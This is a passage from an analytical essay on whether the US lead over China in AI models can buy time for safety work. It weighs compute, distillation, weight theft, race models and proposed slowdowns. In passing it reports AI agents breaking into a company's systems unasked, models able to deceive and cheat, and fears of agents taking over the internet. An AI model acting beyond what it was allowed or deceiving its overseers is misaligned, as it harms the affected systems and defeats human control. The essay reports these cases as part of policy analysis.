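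### Why a follower may score well for its compute

If the estimates of American compute are roughly right, something else has to explain the unexpectedly high scores of Kimi K2.5 and R1. One possible explanation is that a follower can use methods others have published and skip experiments others have found useless. Release dates may also understate how much newer the follower's methods are. If OpenAI settled on its methods for GPT-5 several months before the release, while Moonshot kept adopting new ones until shortly before its own release, Moonshot's methods could be a year newer. Average efficiency growth over that year would then account for a factor of six and leave almost nothing unexplained.

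In a 2024 forecast, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that better methods and cheaper hardware would cut the cost of training a model of any given capability about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. It expected the frontier to become more expensive to reach, while older capabilities would become cheap enough for many developers to match them some time after a few leaders had.

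A follower can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. The stronger model's compute then contributes to the follower's score without appearing in the follower's compute total. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimate. Distillation could explain a high starting level as well as a single good result, because a follower can repeat it each time the leader releases a better model.

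*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against explaining the gap through efficiency. It attributes 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance at the frontier to training compute, and only 14 to 18 percent of the differences across all models to developer-specific advantages. If so, a developer with far less compute should fall clearly behind. Kimi K2.5 isn't necessarily an exception, though, because it matched a level OpenAI had reached almost six months earlier, and by January the best American models in Epoch AI's data scored about 154. Compute may largely determine which developer reaches a new level first but matter much less for which one reaches it second.

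Hardware and software advantages are also harder to separate than the equation suggests, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Dividing a model into specialized parts might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If two developers used this idea, one at each scale, the larger one would seem to have methods 3.6 times as good, even though both knew the same things and its real advantage was in hardware. Ho and colleagues caution that they had too little data to test whether efficiency grows faster at larger scales. If it does, the developer with less compute should gain less from each new idea, which would make Kimi K2.5's score harder to explain.

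The remaining possibility is that the benchmarks overstate the follower's performance. Ihle found open models about four months further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. At 14 ECI points a year, four months is between four and five points, about as large as the unexplained part of the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Familiarity with public benchmark questions could therefore account for the whole discrepancy, though the comparison is rough because Ihle used different tests and a different method.

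Limits on compute during tests may also hide part of a lead. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that letting models use more compute during a test changes their measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the frontier appears to advance. If the leader's models make better use of extra compute than the follower's do, a tight limit will make the two look closer than they are.

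What a hardware advantage is worth depends on which of these explanations is right. If the estimates of American compute are too high, the hardware advantage in that pair was small, and a larger one could still produce a wide gap in models. If ideas spread quickly or distillation works well, even a large advantage will produce only a short lead. If the benchmarks overstate the follower's performance, the advantage has already produced a wider gap than the scores show. The evidence doesn't distinguish well between these cases, though the errors in compute estimates and the effect of private benchmarks are each large enough to matter on their own.

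### Will hardware matter more later?

Several forecasters expect China's chip shortage to widen the gap in models. Blablová and Rahman thought China would be at a substantial disadvantage in scaling AI for at least the rest of the decade. In November 2026, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, the state of China's chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

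Converting compute to time gives an idea of how far Chinese models could fall behind if imports stopped. Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Chinese and American developers had compute in that proportion and equally good methods, Chinese models would be about a year behind. In Epoch AI's forecast for 2028, which assumes Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's output is a hundred times Huawei's. On the same assumptions about developers, that gap would put Chinese models about 17 months behind. Neither lag would appear immediately, because Chinese developers would still have the foreign chips they had already installed.

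Competition for chips could also become more severe. Leading American laboratories have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's supply has grown because others still hold most of it. Epoch AI expects this to end within a few years if the laboratories' share keeps growing. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. A country with a small supply would presumably reach that limit sooner. Serving users makes the problem worse because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI.

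Parrack, of the research organization Forethought, argues that the same compute advantage could become more valuable as AI does more of the research, because a laboratory with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is roughly the square root of its advantage.

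Suppose the follower's efficiency grows at the average rate, the leader's grows 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, and both increase training compute at the same rate. The leader would gain about 19 ECI points a year and the follower 13, so the backward lag would grow by about four months a year. Given Parrack's figures, this is an upper estimate because it assumes that none of the leader's extra ideas reach the follower.

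The opposing forecast is that efficiency gains will keep the gap narrow. McCandlish expects AI's growing role in algorithmic research to speed up progress even if training runs don't become much larger. If the follower obtains the new methods quickly, the faster progress shortens its lag in months. If efficiency grew 20-fold a year instead of sixfold, and training compute grew as before, a ninefold compute advantage would be worth six months instead of eight. But the score gap would still be almost nine points, so the shorter lag would not mean the two sides' models had become more alike.

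In the near term, the narrow-gap forecast has more support, because Chinese developers can still use foreign chips and many frontier training runs are smaller than outsiders thought. The case for a widening gap depends on changes that have only partly happened. Export controls would have to cut off most foreign chips, or American laboratories would have to keep their best methods from spreading while AI takes over more of the research. The second change could widen the gap even if China's chips improved on schedule, because the advantage would come from what American laboratories learned with their extra compute.

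## Whether a lead gives time for safety

People who see a lead as time for safety work usually argue that a leader can afford to slow down, while a developer with a rival close behind can't. The argument has four steps:

1. The developer is ahead of its rivals.
2. It can slow down for a while without being overtaken.
3. It will use that time for safety work.
4. The work will succeed before the time runs out.

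The best-known recent version comes from Amodei, who in September 2026 gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet. He argued that an "extra year or two" of work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without giving up the American lead.

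### Being ahead of the nearest rival

A company's lead over its nearest rival limits how long it can spend on safety without being overtaken. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's November essay in which he says American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI or Google would probably pass it long before any Chinese company did. Amodei therefore proposes that companies in democratic countries slow down together, so that the limit would be their longer lead over China. Some of that coordination is legally difficult and would need the government's help.

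A slowdown for everyone would also tend to preserve the current ranking. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. That is a good reason for outsiders to check what companies do, as Amodei also proposes, but it doesn't show that the lead is too short to use.

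A more basic objection is that a developer has to race to get a lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks a leading company is better placed to get others to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that racing for this reason pushes others to race too, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

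Arithmetic supports part of this objection. Suppose two developers are tied at 150 points and each gains 15 a year, so both reach 160 after eight months. If one of them speeds up to 20 points a year, it reaches 160 after six months. If it then pauses, its rival catches up two months later, at eight months. Gaining a lead and then using it to pause has not delayed when the frontier passes 160.

The leader has exchanged two months of work on weaker models for two months with a stronger one. That could be worthwhile if safety researchers learn more from stronger models. Amodei thinks they do, and compares a slowdown in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the exchange is bad if the rival speeds up in response, or if the leader doesn't stop once it has the stronger model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves developers less time for safety research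 at every level of capability and makes them less willing to hold back when a test shows danger.

### How long the leader can slow down

The time available to a leader that stops is the forward lag, G / rB (the score gap divided by the follower's yearly gain). The backward lag won't do here, because it depends on the leader's past pace and not on the follower's future one. If the leader slows to r points a year instead of stopping, the gap closes at rB − r points a year, so

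time until the follower draws level = G / (rB − r)

If r is at least rB, the follower never draws level. For A and B, whose scores are 160 and 150 and whose usual rates are 20 and 15 points a year, the formulas give these results:

| A's pace after slowing | Time until B draws level | Score at that point | Delay to A's usual schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 8 months | 160 | 8 months |
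| 5 points a year | 12 months | 165 | 9 months |
| 10 points a year | 24 months | 180 | 12 months |
| 15 points a year | Never | – | Grows by 3 months a year |

The last column matters most for safety because it shows how much later each level of capability arrives. At 5 points a year, A takes 12 months to reach 165 instead of the usual three, so the gain is nine months rather than the full 12.

Slowing gradually gives A more time than stopping in this example only because B advances more slowly than A does at full speed. If both normally gained 20 points a year, a 10-point lead would allow a six-month delay whether A stopped at once or spread the slowdown over several years. The longest a leader can delay reaching any level of capability without falling behind is the time by which it would otherwise have beaten its rival to that level.

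These limits make the "extra year or two" hard to get from an American lead of 6 to 12 months. In July, the trend for Chinese models put them a little under eight months from matching the score of Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model. A one-year delay would therefore need a lead that was already growing, or something that slowed the follower.

An American slowdown might also slow the follower. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distill from or steal. If this cut B's pace from 15 to 10 points a year, A could stop for 12 months instead of eight, or slow to 5 points a year for two years instead of one. Nobody has a good estimate of this effect, but some Chinese models score unexpectedly high for their compute, which is at least consistent with a lot of borrowing.

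Theft can shorten a lead, because a follower that steals a model's weights doesn't have to develop a model that matches the leader's score. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and notes that the leading laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a state. A leader could use a pause to improve its security, but if it doesn't, it could lose the whole eight-month lead in a day.

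Measurement errors shorten the time a careful leader can count on. If the true gap between A and B could be from 7 to 13 points, A could stop completely for 5.6 to 10.4 months before B catches up. A would have to plan for the lower figure, or for less if B might have a better model that it hasn't released.

### Racing to the Precipice

A lead also affects how many precautions a developer is willing to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled this with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions cost it ground in the race:

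score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's capability is Δ above that of the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The second team has no reason to cut its safety that far as long as

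s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. Halving the enmity raises the safety level as much as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With the same lead, it chooses a level of 0.6 if the enmity is 0.5, and complete safety if the enmity is 0.3.

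Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether it is in a close race, so it chooses at least a moderate level of safety. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close. A close race is more likely with more teams, because the leader's average margin over the second team is μ/(n + 1) for n teams. With μ = 2, the margin falls from 0.67 with two teams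 to 0.33 with five.

In the model, risk is always lowest when teams have no information, but either of the other two cases can be the riskier one. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when capabilities are public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own. A low μ means that cutting corners on safety matters more than skill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes μ as how hard the AI is to build relative to how hard it is to make fully safe.

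The model defines a lead as a gap in scores and does not include time. Applying it to a real developer would require knowing how much capability the developer gives up by taking a given precaution, which surely varies. A security audit may set a developer back very little, while a ban on using the newest model for research could set it back by months. The direction of the result is therefore more useful than the percentages.

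The finding on information also depends on each team choosing its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a model in which two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. A disaster ends both firms' profits and becomes more likely as the better firm's capability rises above a safety threshold. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between.

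In the pacing strategy, the firm behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the two firms are tied and not too far above the threshold, both pause. If each can hide its progress for a while, these pauses are harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before the other responds.

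In *Racing to the Precipice*, a tie is the worst position, because a winner with no margin takes no precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both sides can stop when they are tied. Their model is closer to how AI companies behave, since companies release models repeatedly and react to one another, so secrecy about capabilities is probably more dangerous than openness. But neither model includes a follower that stops caring about safety because it is losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The experiment used a simple game and did not study companies, but it suggests that a longer lead could make the leader safer and the follower less safe.

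### Whether the time goes to safety

A developer with a lead may use the extra time for something other than safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacles to slowing down into three: developers prefer earlier profits to later ones, they don't bear the full cost of a disaster, and they are competing with rivals. A lead weakens only the third, so even a developer with no competitors would have some reason to hurry.

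The clearest test so far is a delay that Amodei announced on November 30. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

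Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated for the AI Futures Project that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic did not stop its research. The company can keep improving its methods and use them when the run begins.

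Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a six-week wait for a new model might lose Anthropic customers while hardly changing when much more powerful systems arrive. The estimate of two or three days also counts only the postponement. The extra weeks are worth far more than that if they keep someone from stealing the weights.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to set this period at 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's median estimates for both are longer than for the pretraining delay, because the wait would apply to one model after another:

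| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. The estimates for the longer period also generously assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. A five-month delay would still fit within a lead of 6 to 12 months over China, if the forward lag is that long.

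Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow to 85. Even if six more generations of Claude remain before the critical point, which he considers optimistic, six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks at most.

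A limit on compute would do more. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by about a year. In their hypothetical example, however, most of the freed compute does not go to safety. The company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and uses about 70 percent of what it frees to serve customers. Research on other subjects, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent. Serving customers brings in revenue, which makes the cap easier for a company to accept.

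### Whether the work would succeed in time

Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold gives a way to state what success would require. Suppose the leader is D points above the highest level that developers know how to handle safely, and safety research raises that level by g points a year. If the leader stops, safety takes D/g years to catch up. The lead is long enough if

D / g ≤ G / rB

A has eight months before B catches up. If safety research advances by 12 points a year, A can stop at most 8 points above the safe level and still close the gap in time. If A stops 12 points above, it needs a year and will be four months short. Moving researchers to safety could make up the difference, since at 18 points a year the 12-point gap would close in eight months.

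No accepted scale measures D or g, so people disagree about this step more than any other. Amodei argues for optimism because current models are capable enough to deceive, cheat and attack computers, which gives researchers plenty to study. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even if AI helps with the safety research, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". Larsen and Dean also think the year their cap would gain is most likely too short, and they would use it to set up a more durable system of controls.

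If Lifland is right, no realistic lead over China is long enough, and safety depends on an agreement with the Chinese government. If Amodei is right, a lead of 6 to 12 months covers a good part of the time needed, but not all of it. Amodei's plan also includes negotiations with China, although he expects them to be harder than coordination among democracies.

However, safety work doesn't have to be finished for a delay to be useful. An extra five months could be enough to secure model weights or find one serious fault, even if it is far too short to solve alignment. There is therefore a much stronger case for using a lead on specific, limited tasks than for expecting it to make superintelligence safe.

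### A lead in compute instead of months

Parrack bases the case for slowing down on compute instead, arguing that the ninefold American advantage matters more than a research lead of a few months. In effect, Parrack claims that the leader can slow down and still keep r at or above rB. A laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute, Parrack's figure for a leading American one, could match the compute its rival uses for research with 29 percent of its own, leaving 71 percent for safety, security and serving customers. It could also use twice as much compute for research as the rival, or 57 percent of its total, and continue to extend its lead. The leader can sustain a slower pace for as long as its compute advantage lasts, whereas a lead in months runs out if it stops.

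Parrack adds that slowing down may delay progress less than people expect. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release set OpenAI back weeks to months in 2026, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations that its agents misbehaved. A steadier pace might have prevented some of this. But delays at one company don't show that an industry-wide slowdown would save as much time as it takes.

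Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies continue to compete. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research, the US could match that amount and have about 17 times as much as China left for running AI. The calculation works for the US as a whole, because if China has one unit of compute and the US has nine, spending half a unit each on research leaves the US with 8.5 and China with 0.5.

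Parrack also expects that each leading American laboratory could match such a project with a small fraction of its own compute, which looks optimistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each used an average of 7 to 10 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Half of China's compute would be up to 5 percent of the world's, so matching it could take half or more of one company's compute. However, pooling compute has diminishing returns. If research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures imply, a project with four times the compute works only twice as fast.

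Another danger is that export controls fail while the US is slowing down. If an American laboratory's compute advantage fell from 3.5 times to 1.5, it would need two thirds of its compute just to match its rival, leaving only a third to redirect. Parrack's argument therefore depends on the controls working. For this reason, Amodei combines the slowdown with strict export controls, and Mowshowitz supports three bills to strengthen them.

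The US could also lose its lead by accident. Parrack's case rests only partly on staying ahead, because at equal capability the US could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including several defenders for every attacker. The extra workers would give some protection against a rival with similar models, but much less against a rival with better ones, since a weaker model that cannot find a flaw in a network may not find it in nine attempts either. They also would not stop a badly aligned Chinese system from causing a disaster that affected everyone.

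### Whether slowing down gives the lead away

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, rejects giving up any of the lead. In Leavy's view, a country can win the AI race by providing the open-weight models that others build on or by reaching superintelligence first, and Amodei's slowdown plan threatens both. China is already ahead in open-weight models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

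Downloads measure how widely people use a model, which has little to do with how long a leader can slow down. Leavy's other, stronger point is that a leader that stops until its rival catches up has no lead left, and if its safety work is unfinished, it must then choose between racing from a tie and falling behind. That is a reason against using up the whole lead, but a leader that slowed only to its rival's pace would keep its score gap. Judging by Parrack's figures, American companies could probably do this with compute to spare.

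Bauschard disputes the assumption that the lead is very valuable. Amodei warns that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies avoid, and that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the US can't simply stop, but calls the case for grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government.

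The contradiction weakens the safety argument less than the military one. If AI may escape control, it matters whether the most careful developer is ahead, regardless of what happens with drones. Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would be less careful still needs evidence. Tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 found weak safeguards against misuse, but that is a different problem from losing control of a model.

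A large American lead could also be dangerous in itself, because Beijing might feel pressure to act soon even if Washington sees the lead as a safety margin. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas.

Lifland would respond by pausing research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then trying to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" and try to slow Chinese development by other means. To resume that slowly, the US would have to keep r just high enough to stay ahead, so it would need to know how fast Chinese developers' models were improving, including unreleased ones.

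## Testing a developer's claim to be ahead

In March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have claimed to have the best AI model in the world. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, and its score of 158.6 on the ECI was the highest of any public model. But Anthropic's employees had been using Claude Mythos Preview since February 24, and scaling01 later estimated its score at 161. Anthropic did not announce that model until April 7, so OpenAI led for 33 days if only public models count. If private models count too, Anthropic may have led throughout, but OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.4 Pro before releasing it and may have had something better.

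### Internal and public dates

The length of Anthropic's lead also depends on when the count starts. By scaling01's trend lines, China's best model will reach 161 on March 7, 2027, and Moonshot's will do so on December 23, 2026. Counting from February 24 instead of April 7 makes the forward lag 42 days longer in both cases. The count could also start on June 9, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, which had about the same score.

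| Start of the count | Days until China's trend reaches 161 | Days until Moonshot's trend reaches 161 |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 (Mythos Preview in use at Anthropic) | 376 | 302 |
| April 7 (Mythos Preview announced) | 334 | 260 |
| June 9 (Fable 5 launched) | 271 | 197 |

The lag ranges from six and a half months to just over a year, even though every row uses the same forecasts of Chinese progress. scaling01 used the April date, partly because the model employees had in February may not have been the version Anthropic later described.

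The other reason for using public dates is that nobody outside the companies knows when most other models were first in use. Counting the leader from its internal date and the follower from its public date exaggerates the lead. If the leader holds a model for hL days before release and the follower holds its own for hF days,

internal lag = public lag + hL − hF

If Moonshot held a matching model for 14 days before releasing it, the 42 days would add only 28 days to Anthropic's lead. If both companies waited equally long, the internal and public lags would be the same. scaling01 suggests that American laboratories test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese laboratories, which could add about a month to the published lag.

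### Models that companies hold back

Developers keep some models private for longer, or never release them. In July 2026, scaling01 argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably withholding their most capable models because the law on releasing them was unclear, and guessed that GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 had already finished training. Both companies had released models with those names by September, so the guess is plausible.

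If so, Kimi K3 faced a larger score gap than the public results showed. Its score of 157.3 was 5.2 points below Fable 5's and 8.7 points below the 166 that GPT-6 Astra scored when it came out. At 14 points a year, the first gap corresponds to a forward lag of about four and a half months and the second to about seven and a half months. The backward lag would be the same either way.

Governments can also change which models are public. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. In a comparison of models on sale, Anthropic would have appeared to fall back and then recover within three weeks, even though what it could build had not changed.

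Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. That may be true, but a commercial lead is measured in customers and revenue. A company that holds a model back loses sales but not capability, so it could lose its commercial lead while its lead in capability grew.

Outsiders occasionally learn about private models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses unreleased models, including one identified only as "Model 2". Anthropic has also promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed publicly. Such an analysis would reveal that a stronger model exists, but not necessarily its score on any scale that other companies use.

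Anthropic proposes tracking progress inside laboratories by measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. These three measurements would not settle who is ahead either. The independent evaluators that Anthropic has begun to bring into the company could help more if several companies gave the same evaluators access to their best private models. The evaluators could then compare the models on one set of tests without publishing anything about how they work.

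### One company against another

Individual companies' records are much more uneven than their countries' records. One way to compare companies is to measure how far each one's best public model lagged behind the ECI trend for frontier models, which rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024. The figures below run to February 2026. A negative lag means the company was ahead of the trend.

| Company | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) |
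|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

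A company's lag behind the trend grows by a month every month until it releases a better model, so its largest and smallest lags can fall in the same month. Anthropic was 7.1 months behind just before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and 1.2 months behind just after. Someone could therefore have made Anthropic look strong or weak by moving the comparison date a few days.

A country can lead in AI while some of its companies trail foreign rivals. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, it was 1.8 months behind the trend, while Anthropic, one of America's best laboratories, was about six months behind. DeepSeek was therefore about four months ahead of Anthropic on this scale, even though OpenAI's o1 kept the United States in front. By February 2026, Meta had fallen further behind the trend than DeepSeek or Alibaba had been at any time in the period.

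A national lead is the gap between the best model in one country and the best in another. A company's lead is the gap between it and its nearest rival in any country, which for an American laboratory is usually another American laboratory. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model's estimated score was 2.4 points above GPT-5.4 Pro's and 12.8 points above that of the best Chinese model as of mid-March. At a rate of 14 points a year, those gaps put Anthropic about two months ahead of OpenAI and eleven months ahead of the best Chinese developer.

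Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is both shorter and less certain than the lead over China. Across scaling01's interval for Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have been anywhere from slightly behind OpenAI to about six months ahead, while the lead over China would have been 8 to 15 months. The same evidence can therefore show that a country is ahead without showing which of its companies leads.

The choice of index also matters more for companies. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Google was already behind the Chinese developers, and that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 if their trends continued. On the ECI, Anthropic was pulling away from Moonshot, and even the ECI may underrate Anthropic. Epoch AI found that, after general capability, the largest pattern in its benchmark results set Claude models apart from the rest, and a single score can't represent both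 patterns.

Faster progress shortens such a lead further. METR estimates that the pace has about doubled since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the earlier pace was 15 points a year, a 2.4-point lead equaled 58 days of progress. At twice that pace it equals about 29 days, or 19 to 45 across METR's range, and a rival could easily erase it with a single release.

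### How much distillation shortens a lead

A lead can also shrink because the follower learns from the leader's models. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum on July 15, 2026 that "virtually all of China's leading labs" were distilling American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. Anthropic was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week" that helped with distillation.

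The number of accounts shows how hard Anthropic is trying to stop distillation, but not how much the distillers have learned. scaling01 accepts that some of the gains in Chinese models came from distillation and that its extent is unknown. Strictly, distillation requires access to the stronger model itself, but some people also use the term when a developer has a stronger model judge a weaker one's answers, which anyone with an account can do.

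scaling01 looked for an effect in the rate of progress. Since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. The difference remained after a correction for the index's upper limit, which makes gains harder for models that already score highly. This could be a sign of distillation, but scaling01 lists several other explanations:

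- Following is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which directions work.
- The index tests well-known skills that developers can train for directly.
- Moonshot and Zhipu were the fastest-improving Chinese laboratories, so choosing them for the comparison favors China.
- The period may simply have been a lucky one.

Chhabra's estimate implies that distillation had halved the American lead, cutting it by six to nine months, or 7 to 10.5 ECI points at 14 points a year. As a rough check, Kimi K2.5 scored about 4.5 points more than its compute and average progress in methods would predict, which is equivalent to a little under four months. Even if distillation explained all of that excess, its effect would be smaller than Chhabra's lower figure of six months. Distillation could be worth six months only if it also accounted for most of the gain attributed to average progress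 in methods. I wouldn't rule this out, because the compute estimates are poor, but a lead of 12 to 18 months without distillation looks high.

Distillation affects which date matters. Distilling a model requires sending it questions, so a rival couldn't have started distilling Mythos Preview on February 24, when only employees could use it. If rivals always need the same time to catch up after a release, a developer that waits another 42 days before releasing a model adds 42 days to its internal lead, but it gives up sales and makes customers wait.

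### Theft of a model's weights

Theft is faster than distillation and doesn't depend on a release. A thief who copied the weights of Mythos Preview in March 2026 would have had a better model than any on the market, and would have been ahead if the lead were measured by public dates.

How long the effect lasts depends on what the thief can do with the weights. In the example of A and B, A scores 160 and gains 20 points a year, while B scores 150 and gains 15. Without a theft, B would be nine months behind after a year. If B steals A's model today and can improve on it at its usual pace, B will be at 175 after a year and A at 180, which puts B three months behind. If B can run the model but learns nothing from it, B's own models catch up with the stolen one after eight months. B is then nine months behind at the end of the year, as it would have been without the theft, although it had the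 use of a better model for those eight months.

The second possibility assumes that B's researchers get no help from the stolen model. That becomes less realistic as AI does more of the research, because B could use the stolen model to do research as well as offer it as a product.

A lead in chips would remain after the theft, because B would need chips for every copy of the model it ran, even though one copy of the weights file is enough for a whole country. With the compute advantage that Parrack estimates, a leading American laboratory could run about 3.5 times as many copies as a Chinese counterpart. As scaling01 points out, in an all-out race it would matter whether a country had a million of Nvidia's newest chips or only older, slower ones. The theft would free some compute for B, which could run the stolen model on chips it would otherwise have needed to train a comparable one.

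Stealing a chip design would help much less than stealing a model. Huawei would still need enough high-bandwidth memory and a factory able to make the chip. Smugglers can bring in finished chips, but each one adds only its own computing capacity.

A lead that depends on keeping model weights secret can last only as long as security prevents their theft. For AI that can do the work of a top research team, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry have security good enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research and close monitoring of its internal development, but doesn't promise to reach that level. Its current security standard, as amended in May 2025, doesn't cover attacks by sophisticated insiders.

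### What safety policies require of a leader

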